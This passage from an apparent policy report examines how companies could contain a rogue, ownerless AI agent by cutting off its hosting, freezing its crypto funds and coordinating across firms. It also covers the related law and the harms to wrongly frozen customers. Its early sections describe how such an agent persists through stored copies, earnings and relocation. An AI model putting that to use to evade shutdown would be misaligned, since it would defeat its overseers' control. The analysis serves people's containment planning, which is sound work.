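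Stored copies make the agent even harder to eliminate. A file on a disk doesn't earn or spend money or send messages, so companies have no activity to detect. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the weights will remain available to download whatever happens to the agent. A much smaller set of files, such as its instructions, its memory and the keys to its wallets, makes it this particular agent. Deleting every copy of those files would end it, though anybody could start another one like it.

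Segerie is therefore probably right that companies could not eliminate a capable agent by cutting it off, since they can only cut off their own customers. The optimists may still be right that companies could keep it small. How much that would help depends on what the remaining copies can do. A few weak copies on household devices would be a nuisance, but if the model can break into well-defended systems, a few copies could do great harm even if they never spread further.

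### Damage to everyone else

Pursuing the last few copies also means cutting off services that other people share. A host can shut down one rented machine without affecting its other customers. If a small host refuses to act, the companies that connect it to the internet could cut off the whole host. If it had 5,000 customers, this would disconnect 4,999 others to stop one agent, which could move anyway if it had a copy elsewhere. Blocking an exchange or freezing a lending platform's main address would also affect other users. If an agent were running on a family's television, the internet provider might have to disconnect the whole household.

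As cut-offs widen, the damage grows much faster than the benefit. The last 5% of copies are likely to be in the places that are hardest to search, and reaching them would mean cutting off the services that the most people depend on. Vermeer describes the extreme case of shutting down the internet, which could disrupt industrial controls, finance, traffic and emergency services, and would still only contain the AI. People would then have to coordinate the hunt for the remaining copies without the internet. Companies could face a smaller version of this problem, because the staff responding to an agent use cloud services too. They would need a way to reach one another that didn't depend on the services they were about to switch off.

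It makes sense, then, to start with the narrowest cut-off that would work and to widen it only if the agent's expected harm justifies the damage. Taking a host offline might be justified if the agent were attacking hospitals, but hardly if it were selling translations to pay for its hosting.

### What companies would have to settle in advance

Vermeer also concludes that planning before a crisis allows responses that nobody can organise during one, including rapid local and national responses instead of one drastic global action. Timing is the clearest reason to plan private cut-offs in advance.

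Suppose the 100 copies in the earlier example, converting at a 1% loss, are spread evenly over five hosts. If all five hosts act in the same hour and each finds 95% of its copies, about five remain. If only one host acts in the first week and removes all 20 of its copies, the other 80 earn enough in that week to bring the total to about 124, which is more than there were at the start. The agent would also have had a week's warning.

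Companies would have to agree on who may raise the alarm and what evidence is enough before they could all act in the same hour. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior American security officials. Establishing who was responsible was a key need in shaping the international response. Companies could avoid much of this difficulty by basing cut-offs on conduct. A host can drop a machine that is attacking other computers, and an issuer can freeze stolen tokens, without knowing whether a person or an AI is behind the attack or theft. This approach wouldn't cover an agent that had done nothing wrong except run without an owner.

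The companies would also need a way to combine their information. An issuer sees addresses and a host sees accounts and machines, so neither can use the other's list directly, but payments can link the two. If a host tells an issuer which address paid for a suspicious machine, the issuer can look for other payments from that address, which may lead to other hosts. Sharing these records raises privacy questions that are much easier to settle before an emergency than during one.

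A host that finds a machine running a copy of the agent could disconnect it and keep its contents for investigators instead of wiping it, because the files may show where the other copies are and which addresses they use. Companies might also watch the first copy they find for a few hours before anyone cuts it off, to locate others. Waiting is risky if the agent is doing harm or can make another copy in 30 minutes, so somebody needs the authority to decide when to stop watching.

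Competition law limits rival companies' freedom to agree to refuse a customer, so they might have to share warnings and each decide separately whether to cut off an agent. That would be slower than a joint order, though the companies could still rehearse the process. The arrangement can bind only the companies that join, and an agent looking for a new host would have good reason to try the others.

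## When a private cut-off is voluntary and when the state is behind it

Companies could rehearse a joint response to a rogue agent, but the call to start it might come from a government official who has no law about rogue agents to rely on. In that case, how free the companies are to refuse affects who is accountable for a mistake and sometimes whether the cut-off is lawful.

### Four degrees of pressure

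A company can be under a lot of pressure even when no law or court order requires a cut-off. A simple way to measure the pressure is to ask what the state would do if the company refused.

- In an unprompted choice, no official has asked for anything. Victims, journalists or customers may have pressed the company hard, but the state would do nothing if it refused.
- In an informal request, an official asks, and the company can say no without legal consequences.
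- In a threat, an official connects refusal with some punishment, such as an investigation or a fine. No law requires the cut-off, but the company has reason to fear saying no.
- In a legal order, a court or authorised agency commands the cut-off and can punish a company that disobeys.

Some legal duties apply without an order. A company subject to US law must block a sanctioned person's property as soon as it holds any, so a freeze under sanctions should be grouped with freezes made under legal orders.

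| Case | What the company faced | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare drops the Daily Stormer, 2017 | Public anger | Unprompted choice |
| Microsoft disables services used by Unit 8200, 2025 | A newspaper investigation | Unprompted choice |
| Amazon drops WikiLeaks, 2010 | A Senate committee's inquiry, which Amazon denied was the reason | Disputed |
| Exchanges block money from the Bybit theft, 2025 | An FBI notice that "encourages" blocking | Informal request, apart from sanctions duties |
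| Tether freezes 44.7 million USDT, April 2025 | A request from Bulgarian police | Informal request, according to the company now suing Tether |
| Visa and Mastercard abandon Backpage, 2015 | A sheriff's letter | Threat |
| Circle freezes 16 business wallets, March 2026 | A sealed civil case in the United States | Legal order |

The hardest distinction to make is between a request and a threat, because an official who can punish a company seldom needs to say so.

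A cut-off can also become less voluntary while it is in force. Circle froze USDC in the first hour of the Binance theft after Binance and the US government asked it to. In November, a court in Abu Dhabi ordered Circle and 17 other firms to keep the stolen tokens frozen and set a further hearing for December 1, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026). Circle can therefore no longer lift the freeze on its own. Thompson (2026), in *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack*, reports that the US Justice Department has asked a court for permanent ownership of the USDC. The department's figure of more than $1.1 billion supports the higher of the two totals for what Circle eventually froze.

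### The Drift theft

Seven months earlier, Circle had refused to do the same thing. Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain where people trade derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* (Kubinec, 2026) describes how hackers thought to be working for North Korea posed as a trading firm and approached members of Drift's team at a crypto conference in late 2025. They gained enough trust to get deeper access to Drift's systems, and on April 1, 2026 they took $285 million.

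The hackers stole many different cryptocurrencies and converted them into USDC, a token whose issuer, Circle, could freeze it. The Bybit and Binance thieves did the reverse. The hackers then moved the USDC to Ethereum through Circle's Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol, which destroys tokens on one blockchain and creates the same number on another once Circle's software has signed a confirmation. So Circle could intervene either by freezing the addresses or by withholding the confirmations.

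Circle did neither. About $230 million crossed to Ethereum over roughly six hours. The crypto news outlet Unchained initially put the amount only at tens of millions, but also reported that the transfers took hours and all fell within the American working day. A blockchain investigator known as ZachXBT wrote that Circle "was asleep". Another researcher, Specter, noticed that the attacker left USDC in several wallets for one to three hours before converting it and avoided Tether's token. Specter took this to mean that the attacker was confident Circle wouldn't act.

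At an even pace, $230 million in six hours is about $640,000 a minute. A freeze one hour after the transfers began would have missed about $38 million and could have caught up to $190 million. Tether needed 23 minutes from the first warning in the Binance theft, so a one-hour response was a reasonable expectation.

### The case for waiting, and the case against

Circle defended itself on principle. Nine days after the theft, one of its executives wrote in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) that the company freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to. The argument is that a power to freeze at will is arbitrary even if the company means well. If Circle could freeze someone's money because it judged him to be a thief, it could do the same to a political campaign or an unpopular business, and every holder of USDC would have to trust its judgment. On this view, the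 rule that delays a freeze on stolen money also protects everybody else. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, told a conference in Seoul that freezing on the company's own initiative would create a "moral quandary".

Critics reply that a remedy is useless if it arrives after the money has gone. In the Drift case, for example, the tokens would have been exchanged for ether before a judge could have read an application.

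Critics also accuse Circle of inconsistency, because nine days before the Drift theft it had frozen the 16 business wallets in the sealed civil case. According to Unchained, these belonged to unrelated companies, including exchanges, casinos and payment processors. One was a program that connects Ethereum to another blockchain. ZachXBT called the freeze potentially the most incompetent he had seen in five years of investigations. But the two decisions are consistent, because Circle had legal process when it froze the business wallets and none when it left the stolen Drift funds alone. The March freeze does undermine the assumption that legal process keeps innocent people safe, since it hit working businesses even with a court case behind it.

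A better objection is that Circle's rules gave it more discretion than its defence implied. According to AMLBot, Circle's published policy lets it deny access to an address to comply with the law or to protect the security or integrity of the network. AMLBot reads the second ground as covering hacks in which stolen funds are about to move. The policy's own example is much narrower: a theft of the keys that create USDC. Circle could therefore fairly say that Drift did not qualify, but the policy would also have let it decide that Drift did.

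In *Circle CEO Defends Much-Critiqued Response to Drift Hack*, Inabinet partly sides with Circle because he thinks a system in which issuers freeze money under social pressure is unstable. He is less persuaded by Circle's claim that it needs new law. He argues that Circle, as a registered money services business, already has to run anti-money-laundering controls and already has the discretion to freeze funds.

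### Tether's "sole discretion"

Unlike Circle, Tether claims the power to freeze tokens when the law does not require it. Its terms, which AMLBot quotes, allow a freeze where the law requires one or "where Tether, in its sole discretion, determines it is prudent to do so". Tether has used this discretion for small sums as well as large ones. In July 2025, after a customer of an exchange reported a hack, it froze $85,877 in the victim's wallet.

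An issuer with discretion can also choose not to act. When the US Treasury sanctioned the mixing service Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle promptly froze USDC at the listed addresses. Tether declined to freeze its tokens there and said it was waiting for instructions from law enforcement. Circle is usually the more cautious of the two about freezing, but here it was following a legal duty, and Tether, then based outside the United States, didn't think it had one. Weeks and Kharif report criticism that Tether has no consistent method, sometimes letting tokens go and sometimes holding them indefinitely.

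This makes Tether faster and less predictable. For someone hoping to stop a rogue agent, the "sole discretion" clause is about as helpful as a contract term can be, because Tether wouldn't have to show that the agent had broken any law. For someone whose address merely looks like an agent's, the same clause is alarming. (Like the other applications to AI agents in this section, this is an inference.)

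The Drift affair also showed that a freezing policy can win or lose business for a stablecoin issuer. Tether put up $127.5 million in loans and grants to help Drift recover, and Drift announced that it would settle trades in USDT instead of USDC when it reopened. Kubinec quotes a Solana marketer who exchanged $45,000 of USDC for USDT and compared the swap to voting. Few others switched. The supply of each token on Solana barely changed over the following day, and USDC remained well ahead, at about $8.1 billion to $3 billion.

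### What had changed by October

Circle acted within the hour in the Binance theft, although the law had not changed since April. Congress had not passed the protection from lawsuits that Circle wanted, and the new federal stablecoin law had not taken effect.

The most likely difference is that the US government asked. Accounts of the Drift theft mention pleas to Circle but no government request while the money was moving. Circle's position in April also left some room to act on such a request. Its blog post referred to legal compulsion, but according to Inabinet's report of the Seoul speech, Allaire said Circle would act when law enforcement or courts directed it to. A call from federal agents meets Allaire's version of the rule but probably not the blog's. On that reading, Circle stopped requiring a court order but still required a request from someone in authority.

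It probably also helped that the sum was more than 20 times as large, that Binance could confirm at once that the transfers were unauthorised, and that Circle had just spent the spring being blamed for Drift. If North Korea was responsible, sanctions also obliged Circle to block the money, though the FBI didn't name the culprits until two days later. So the case doesn't establish that Circle now freezes funds on a victim's word alone.

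### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, is the first US federal statute written for stablecoins. The text, U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27*, defines a "lawful order" as a final and valid requirement under federal law that an issuer seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its stablecoins. The order must come from a court or from an agency acting within its statutory powers, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review or appeal. Issuers must have the technology to carry out such orders and must obey them.

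The Act applies the same requirement to foreign issuers whose coins trade on the American market, according to a summary the Senate Banking Committee published before the bill passed. This matters for Tether, which is now based in El Salvador. The summary also lists a duty to have policies for blocking, freezing and rejecting transactions that violate federal or state law.

The Act requires issuers to have an off switch but doesn't change the rules on using it voluntarily. A police officer's email is not a lawful order. An issuer may still act on such an email, but the Act doesn't require it to, and doesn't protect it from a lawsuit if the officer was wrong.

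Regulators have written only some of the detailed rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main rule under the GENIUS Act in October 2026. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the rule takes effect on January 18, 2027, the same day as the Act, and covers reserves, redemption, custody and risk management. The OCC left money laundering and sanctions, the areas most relevant to freezing, for a separate rule.

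The Treasury had proposed its own version of those parts in April. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that issuers would also have to be able to block unlawful transfers on the secondary market, between people who have never dealt with the issuer. Almost everyone who holds a stablecoin, including any agent, is on the secondary market. The Treasury proposed that the final rule apply 12 months after it is issued, so even a rule issued in December 2026 would not apply until December 2027. The Treasury made a further proposal in August, and *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) describes it as extending liability under the Act to exchanges.

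### The protection Congress has not passed

In April, Circle complained that it had the tools to act quickly but not the legal protection. The protection it hoped for is in the U.S. Senate's *CLARITY Act*, a broad bill on crypto markets. Section 10305 would let an issuer or exchange hold a transaction, conversion or withdrawal for up to 30 days. A written request from a law enforcement agency could extend the hold by another 150 days.

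A company that imposed such a hold in good faith would be immune from private lawsuits over it if it met three conditions:

1. It reasonably believed that the transaction related to an actual or attempted violation of state or federal law, or it had received a written request from a law enforcement agency. The request would have to name a specific wallet, address, account or transaction reasonably suspected of a link to illicit activity, and give a contact at the agency.
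2. It made reasonable efforts to tell the customer. It could skip this step if it reasonably decided that telling the customer would impede law enforcement, or if the agency asked it not to.
3. It notified a law enforcement agency or the Federal Trade Commission as soon as practicable, unless an agency had made the request in the first place.

It would also have to record its reasons and keep that record for three years. The bill expressly doesn't require anyone to impose a hold, and it leaves the government free to bring enforcement actions.

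The law firm Croke Fairchild's *CLARITY* (July 2026), which analyses the clause under its earlier number, calls the written request the clause's main innovation. "Reasonably suspected" is a lower standard than the probable cause a judge would require, and no judge takes part at any point in the 180 days. The firm expects civil liberties objections but thinks the limits on time and targets are at least an answer to them. It also compares the clause to an existing safe harbour for banks. That comparison is generous, because the text of the banking provision protects a bank for reporting a suspicious customer, not for holding the customer's money.

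The clause would make informal requests much more powerful without making them compulsory, because a company that complied would be immune from the customer's lawsuit, while one that refused would gain nothing by refusing. If the agency asked for silence, the customer might not learn of the request for months. Inabinet's worry about immunity without accountability seems justified here. A hold that expired after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it would have met most of Circle's stated need.

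Foreign issuers would qualify only if they had registered with the OCC, and cloud hosts wouldn't qualify at all. A separate clause, section 10906, would require issuers to issue replacement stablecoins after a freeze when a lawful order required it, according to a summary from Senator Lummis's office. Circle has generally not done this.

None of this is law. PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) reports that a procedural vote on September 15 failed to advance the bill, and Popowicz's *US Clarity Act fails again in Senate* (2026) notes that it was not the first failure. The current text lapses if the Senate does not advance it by January 3, 2027. EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026) reports a prediction by the head of a crypto company. That is one executive's guess, but in December 2026 the bill had little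 chance of passing before the new Congress arrived. An issuer that places a hold on suspicious tokens on its own initiative still has to rely on its terms of service and on ordinary defences in court.

### When pressure becomes unlawful

American courts allow officials to ask, argue and criticise, but forbid them from using the threat of government power to make a company suppress someone else's speech. The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices about "objectionable" titles, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution, and the distributors stopped selling the books. The Court rejected the commission's claim that it was only giving advice.

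In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), the court applied the rule to payments. Backpage ran classified advertisements, including adult ones, and Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, regarded it as a marketplace for sex trafficking. He had already lost a lawsuit against Craigslist, a similar site. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official stationery, asking them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards on Backpage. He mentioned the federal money-laundering law and asked each company for a contact person within a week. Both companies cut Backpage off within days.

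Dart had no authority to punish the card companies, and Visa stated that it had not felt threatened. The federal appeals court in Chicago still ruled for Backpage and ordered Dart to stop. It held that a threat can be unlawful even if the official can't carry it out. The court also observed that a payment company is much easier to pressure than a publisher. The card companies earned little from Backpage, so they had good reason to drop it to avoid trouble. An exchange or cloud host would have even less reason to fight for a customer that might be an AI agent spending $40 a day.

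*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who had real power as head of New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. It also alleged that she then issued letters urging banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of such customers. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if proven, violated the First Amendment. It considered Vullo's words and tone, whether she had regulatory authority over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing. Vullo could prosecute the illegal insurance policies that had prompted her investigation, but she could not offer leniency in exchange for help in punishing the NRA's advocacy.

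A plaintiff can win on the law and still get no remedy. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the rule had not been clear enough when she acted. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a month after its own Vullo decision, the Supreme Court ruled against people who blamed federal officials for social media companies' removal of their posts. The companies had their own reasons to remove such posts, and the plaintiffs could not show that the officials had caused the removals. A company with broad terms of service nearly always has its own reasons to cut off a user.

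The payment blockade of WikiLeaks shows how much government pressure can escape court review. In December 2010, soon after Amazon dropped the site, PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and Bank of America stopped handling its donations. Senator Joseph Lieberman had publicly urged companies to cut ties with it. A PayPal executive at first cited a State Department letter calling WikiLeaks' conduct illegal, but the letter was addressed to WikiLeaks, not PayPal. The companies had imposed something close to a financial sanction, which the Treasury considered but then declined to impose. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue, and in 2011 it began accepting bitcoin. No American court ruled on whether anyone had coerced the companies. The blockade's one clear defeat came in Iceland, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that Visa's local partner had broken its contract by cutting off the company that processed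 the donations.

Operation Choke Point was more systematic. From 2013 the US Justice Department sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment processors to find those that served fraudulent merchants. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of "high-risk" merchant types that included both obvious frauds and legal businesses such as ammunition dealers and payday lenders. Banks could infer that regulators disapproved of these customers, and some lenders lost their accounts. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017. Payday lenders sued, and in a 2019 settlement the FDIC acknowledged that some of its employees had acted inconsistently with its policies.

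The lenders' main claim was about due process, not free speech, because lending money isn't speech. A due process claim is harder to win, and the lenders had failed to get an early injunction. Most of the ways a rogue agent might earn money wouldn't count as speech either.

In August 2025 President Trump responded to complaints of this kind with an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting a customer's financial services because of political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the provider disfavours for political reasons. It told regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had restricted customers on these grounds. The order directs government agencies and does not itself give customers the right to an account, but banks now face official pressure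 to keep customers who are merely unpopular as well as to drop dangerous ones.

### Companies that refuse together

A company acting alone may generally choose its customers, as the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer. Anyone injured by such an agreement can sue for three times the damage.

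A good motive is not a defence to an antitrust claim. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. They argued that the copying was itself wrongful. The Court said that even if it was, they were not entitled to set up a private system of enforcement. An official's approval does not make an agreement legal either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and supported their programme to prop up prices, and the Court rejected that defence.

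Courts today condemn a boycott automatically only in limited circumstances, typically when powerful companies combine to shut out a competitor. For most other boycotts, they weigh the benefits and harms. An agreement among hosts to cut off machines that were attacking hospitals would probably survive that test. An agreement to keep out every independently run agent would be harder to defend if the hosts also sold AI services, because they would be excluding their own competitors.

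Companies face much less antitrust risk when they share information than when they agree on what to do with it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to violate antitrust law. TRM Labs' Beacon Network fits this pattern because its members share information but each decides for itself whether to hold a deposit.

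A lawsuit filed in September 2026 suggests that companies can be accused of collusion on little evidence. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The claim has an obvious weakness, because since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have needed facts that suggest an actual agreement, and companies that say similar things may have reached the same view separately. But defending such a case is expensive, so a company's lawyers might well advise it not to join a conference call about a rogue agent.

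The government could reduce that risk through the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives those who follow them a defence to antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate medical supplies. Such an agreement takes weeks or months to set up, so it would have to be in place before a rogue agent appeared.

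### An official's request about an AI agent

Suppose an FBI agent emails Circle, a crypto exchange and a cloud host, saying that an AI system with no owner controls a particular crypto address and server account. The FBI agent asks Circle to freeze the address, the exchange to block it and the host to close the account. No statute covers rogue AI agents, and no judge has seen the evidence.

As written, the email is an informal request, and all three companies can refuse. It would be a threat if the official added that the bureau would consider who had helped when it next reviewed the host's government contracts. The GENIUS Act does not require Circle to comply before or after January 18, because the email is not a lawful order.

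If the AI system has been stealing, the official could get a court order fairly easily. Civil forfeiture is a case against property, so it doesn't need an owner to name as a defendant. Getting the order would still take longer than a theft does. If the system has only been selling translations and paying its rent, it is hard to see what a judge could order, since running without an owner is not in itself a crime.

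If Congress had passed the CLARITY Act, the same distinction would decide whether its immunity applied. Circle and the exchange would be immune from lawsuits for putting a hold on stolen money, but not for putting a hold on money an AI agent had earned honestly. The cloud host would have no immunity in either case and would rely on its terms of service, which are usually broad enough to allow a cut-off, as were the ones AWS used against Parler.

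Immunity would mainly block lawsuits from people or companies that the official had mistaken for an ownerless program, since such a program is unlikely to sue. Because rogue agents are rare, these mistakes could easily outnumber correct identifications.

Free speech would become an issue if the agent published things. Under *Vullo*, officials could ask a host to drop an agent for breaking into computers, but threatening the host because the agent had posted criticism of the government would be a problem. The agent's legal status wouldn't matter, because the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, and the "rogue agent" might turn out to be a person using a chatbot. The fair banking order would matter for a similar reason. An agent has no religion or party, but a bank that closed a controversial customer's account and called it a precaution against AI would have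 to justify the closure.

The email creates little antitrust risk because it went to three companies in different businesses, and each can decide for itself. That would change if the official sent it to the five largest hosts and they conferred before answering. The hosts could safely compare technical evidence about the account, but they should not agree with one another to drop it.

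## What is owed to people who are cut off

Companies that cut customers off on their own judgment will sometimes cut off the wrong people, who need a way to find out what happened and get it corrected. Stablecoin freezes offer the best evidence of how this works today, because several holders have taken Tether to court.

### The lawsuits over frozen USDT

Conduit moves payments across more than 100 countries, partly in stablecoins. In September 2025 Tether froze about $2.76 million in a wallet that Conduit calls the equivalent of its operating bank account. Conduit sued in a federal court in New York on October 5, 2026. Conduit says Tether has never explained the freeze (Baird, 2026, *Conduit sues Tether over $2.76 million freeze*).

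InternetUA's *Conduit подала до суду на Tether через заморожені $2,76 млн у USDT* (2026) reports that Brazil's federal police were investigating Onix, a former Conduit customer, and a related company. Conduit says that Onix stopped using its platform on April 22, 2025, almost a month before Conduit created the wallet, and that none of the wallet's roughly 4,400 transactions involved Onix. It alleges that the police gave a list of suspicious addresses to the T3 Financial Crime Unit, and that Tether then identified more addresses itself, including Conduit's.

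Conduit also says the police confirmed that they had never flagged the wallet. In August 2026 its lawyers gave Tether five working days to release the money and, Conduit says, got no answer. By then Conduit had lost business, laid off staff and closed offices. These are one side's allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

Two Thai businessmen are suing Tether in the same court over a much larger sum, 42.4 million USDT. The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says* confirms part of their complaint from the ledger. Tether froze their ten Ethereum addresses within two and a half minutes on October 30, 2025, and the American seizure warrant is dated February 19, 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Tether Accused in Lawsuit of Improperly Freezing 42.4 Million Stablecoins*, the men sued on August 31, ten months after the freeze. The warrant suggests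 Tether may have been right about the money, but the men went 112 days without access to it before any judge had approved taking it.

An earlier suit concerns the 44.7 million USDT that Tether froze in April 2025 at the request of a Bulgarian police department. According to DL News, the plaintiff, a Texas company called Riverstone, says the police should have gone through the treaties that govern such requests between countries.

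Tether's general position is that it freezes wallets "in coordination with law enforcement" and doesn't act unilaterally on other companies' labels. It told ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, this in 2025 when asked about a different address. That would be a reasonable answer to Riverstone, but not to Conduit if the police really never asked for Conduit's wallet to be frozen.

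A freeze can also affect people who have no tokens at the frozen address. On October 9, 2026, Tether froze 1.45 million USDT in four vaults belonging to THORChain, the service that swaps coins between blockchains. Whale Alert's *Tether blacklists four THORChain vaults holding 1.45 million USDT* (2026) reports that THORChain responded by halting all swaps on Tron, along with deposits and withdrawals by the people who supply its pools. THORChain's co-founder said nobody had warned the team. Tether unfroze the vaults the same day.

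### How long people wait

THORChain waited hours, and Conduit had waited 376 days when it sued. Bitquery looked at addresses that Tether had released by August 12, 2026, and found a median wait of 386 days for the 345 on Ethereum and 49 days for the 958 on Tron. The Ethereum figure leaves out 2,713 addresses that were still frozen, some of which Tether may never release.

Part of the difference may arise because most of Tether's Tron freezes are recent. An address frozen in the spring of 2026 could not have been frozen for a year by August. But quick releases were uncommon on both chains. Tether released 18.8% of the addresses it unfroze on Ethereum, and 23.1% of those it unfroze on Tron, within 30 days.

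Bitquery calls the 1,303 released addresses a "false-positive population", meaning that Tether froze them by mistake. Its evidence is that labelling companies had flagged only four of them as illicit. This is limited evidence, because the same companies had flagged only about 5% of the addresses that were still frozen. Tether also releases addresses for reasons other than mistakes, as it did when the Poly Network thief returned the rest of the money. Tether probably did freeze many of the 1,303 by mistake, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

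People with small balances are the least able to fight a freeze. About one in six of the frozen addresses with any balance held less than $1,000, which wouldn't pay for much of a lawyer's time. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide from the British law firm Edmonds Marshall McMahon (EMM Legal), describes the work a challenge takes. The holder has to find out whether Tether acted on its own or for the police, preserve every record, and prove where the money came from and what it was for. If the police asked for the freeze, the holder has to persuade them too. The holder must also act quickly, because once Tether burns the tokens, the holder can only claim compensation.

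The firm, which sells this service, understates the chance of getting off the blacklist. It says Tether has removed only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses. That matches BlockSec's figure for addresses frozen during 2025, but Bitquery's count for all years is nearly 12%.

### Seven things a cut-off customer might want

Someone whose account stops working will want the company to tell them that it cut them off and why. They will want it to apply its rules consistently to similar customers, and to let them appeal, with a deadline for the decision. If the company was wrong, they may want compensation for their losses. The public needs the company to report enough information to judge how often it makes mistakes.

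| | Stablecoin issuers | Exchanges | Cloud and network companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No warning from Tether, though the freeze appears on the ledger | Often just a deposit that never reaches the balance | About a day for Parler, apparently none for WikiLeaks |
| Reasons | Tether publishes none | Limited by law | Public statements in the famous cases |
| Consistent rules | "Sole discretion" at Tether, official requests at Circle | Each exchange sets its own limit for tainted coins | Broad terms, with exceptions in emergencies |
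| Appeal | No published route at Tether | Customer support, then a regulator or court | Customer support, then a court |
| Time limits | None | None set by the Beacon Network | None, since a drop usually ends the contract |
| Compensation | Only by suing | Only by suing | Only by suing |
| Public reporting | Every freeze, without the reason | Very little | Some, mostly about government requests |

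Issuers do well only on public reporting, and that is because of how blockchains work. Exchanges have a partial excuse for keeping quiet. American law forbids a financial company from telling a customer that it has reported them to the Treasury as suspicious, so its staff may avoid explaining anything related.

Cloud hosts appear to be better than stablecoin issuers and exchanges at giving reasons for a cut-off, but the evidence comes from customers famous enough for reporters to ask about. Since 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required hosting companies to give specific reasons when they suspend a customer over content that is illegal or breaks their terms. It is less clear that this requirement helps a customer whose program the host stopped because of how the program behaved.

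Under the GENIUS Act, a lawful order to freeze tokens must be open to review or appeal. The holder has no such guarantee if an issuer freezes the same tokens after a police officer's email, even though the evidence may be much weaker.

### What a company gains from a freeze

Tether invests the reserves behind its tokens and keeps the interest, even when the tokens are frozen. Conduit therefore wants both its $2.76 million and the profit Tether has made on it. At an illustrative 4% return, that profit would be about $110,000 a year. At the same rate, the roughly $3.7 billion that remained frozen in August, by the earlier estimate from Bitquery's figures, would earn Tether nearly $150 million a year.

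Tether earns the same interest on a token whether or not it is frozen. But a freeze ensures that nobody can redeem the token for a dollar of Tether's reserves. So Tether has little financial reason to freeze an innocent person's tokens, but it also loses nothing by being slow to unfreeze them. An issuer could remove this small conflict of interest by setting aside what it earns on frozen tokens and paying it to whoever turns out to own them.

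Burning involves much more money. If Tether burned $1 million of tokens and never issued replacements, it would keep the whole $1 million. There is no sign that it has done this deliberately, but it had burned $1.43 billion by August, and outsiders can't match each burn to a replacement. Tether could cheaply show whether it replaced the burned tokens by publishing the matches.

A cloud host has a conflict of interest when it cuts off a customer that is also a competitor. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell AI services to the same businesses that rent their machines. If one of them wrongly dropped a start-up whose AI agents competed with its own, some of the start-up's customers might move to the host's product that week, even if the host hadn't intended it. The judge in the Parler case found almost no evidence of an anticompetitive motive, but a host could avoid suspicion by letting someone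 outside its AI business review the decision.

### The money nobody froze

A company can also fail people by not freezing an address. In May 2025 the US Treasury identified the Huione Group, a Cambodian financial firm, as a money launderer for North Korean hackers and scam operations. ICIJ found that a Huione address sent at least $1.4 billion in USDT between the end of August and mid-October. Chainalysis and TRM Labs, both partners of Tether, had labelled the address as Huione's. Tether never froze it, and a tracing specialist whom ICIJ consulted said the company had no legal duty to.

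On October 8, Kamlesh Mungekar, a San Diego man who had lost his retirement savings to a scam, emailed Tether and begged it to freeze the money. Tether replied that it was "not in a position to determine the validity of these transfers". Tracing experts told ICIJ that the address he had named was sending most of its USDT to the same Huione address.

It is hard to see a consistent rule behind Tether's freezes. If Conduit's account is right, Tether froze a payments company's wallet in late September on its own analysis, with no police request for that wallet. In the same weeks, it did not freeze an address that two of its own partners attributed to a known launderer. Tether told ICIJ that freezing a wallet too early can interfere with an investigation. That is sometimes true, since police may want to watch where money goes, and Tether couldn't easily disclose this about a live case.

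Senator Richard Blumenthal publicly demanded Tether's records earlier in 2026. For the US Senate inquiry of September 2026, his investigators then studied 846 wallets that authorities had sanctioned or tried to seize because of links to Iran and its allies. In *Blumenthal Releases PSI Report Detailing how Lutnick-Linked Crypto Firm Tether Props Up* (2026), his office says that 84% of them dealt only or almost only in USDT. It also says that before 2024 Tether didn't consistently freeze wallets listed by counter-terrorism agencies, and that it still fails to block clearly illicit wallets on its own initiative.

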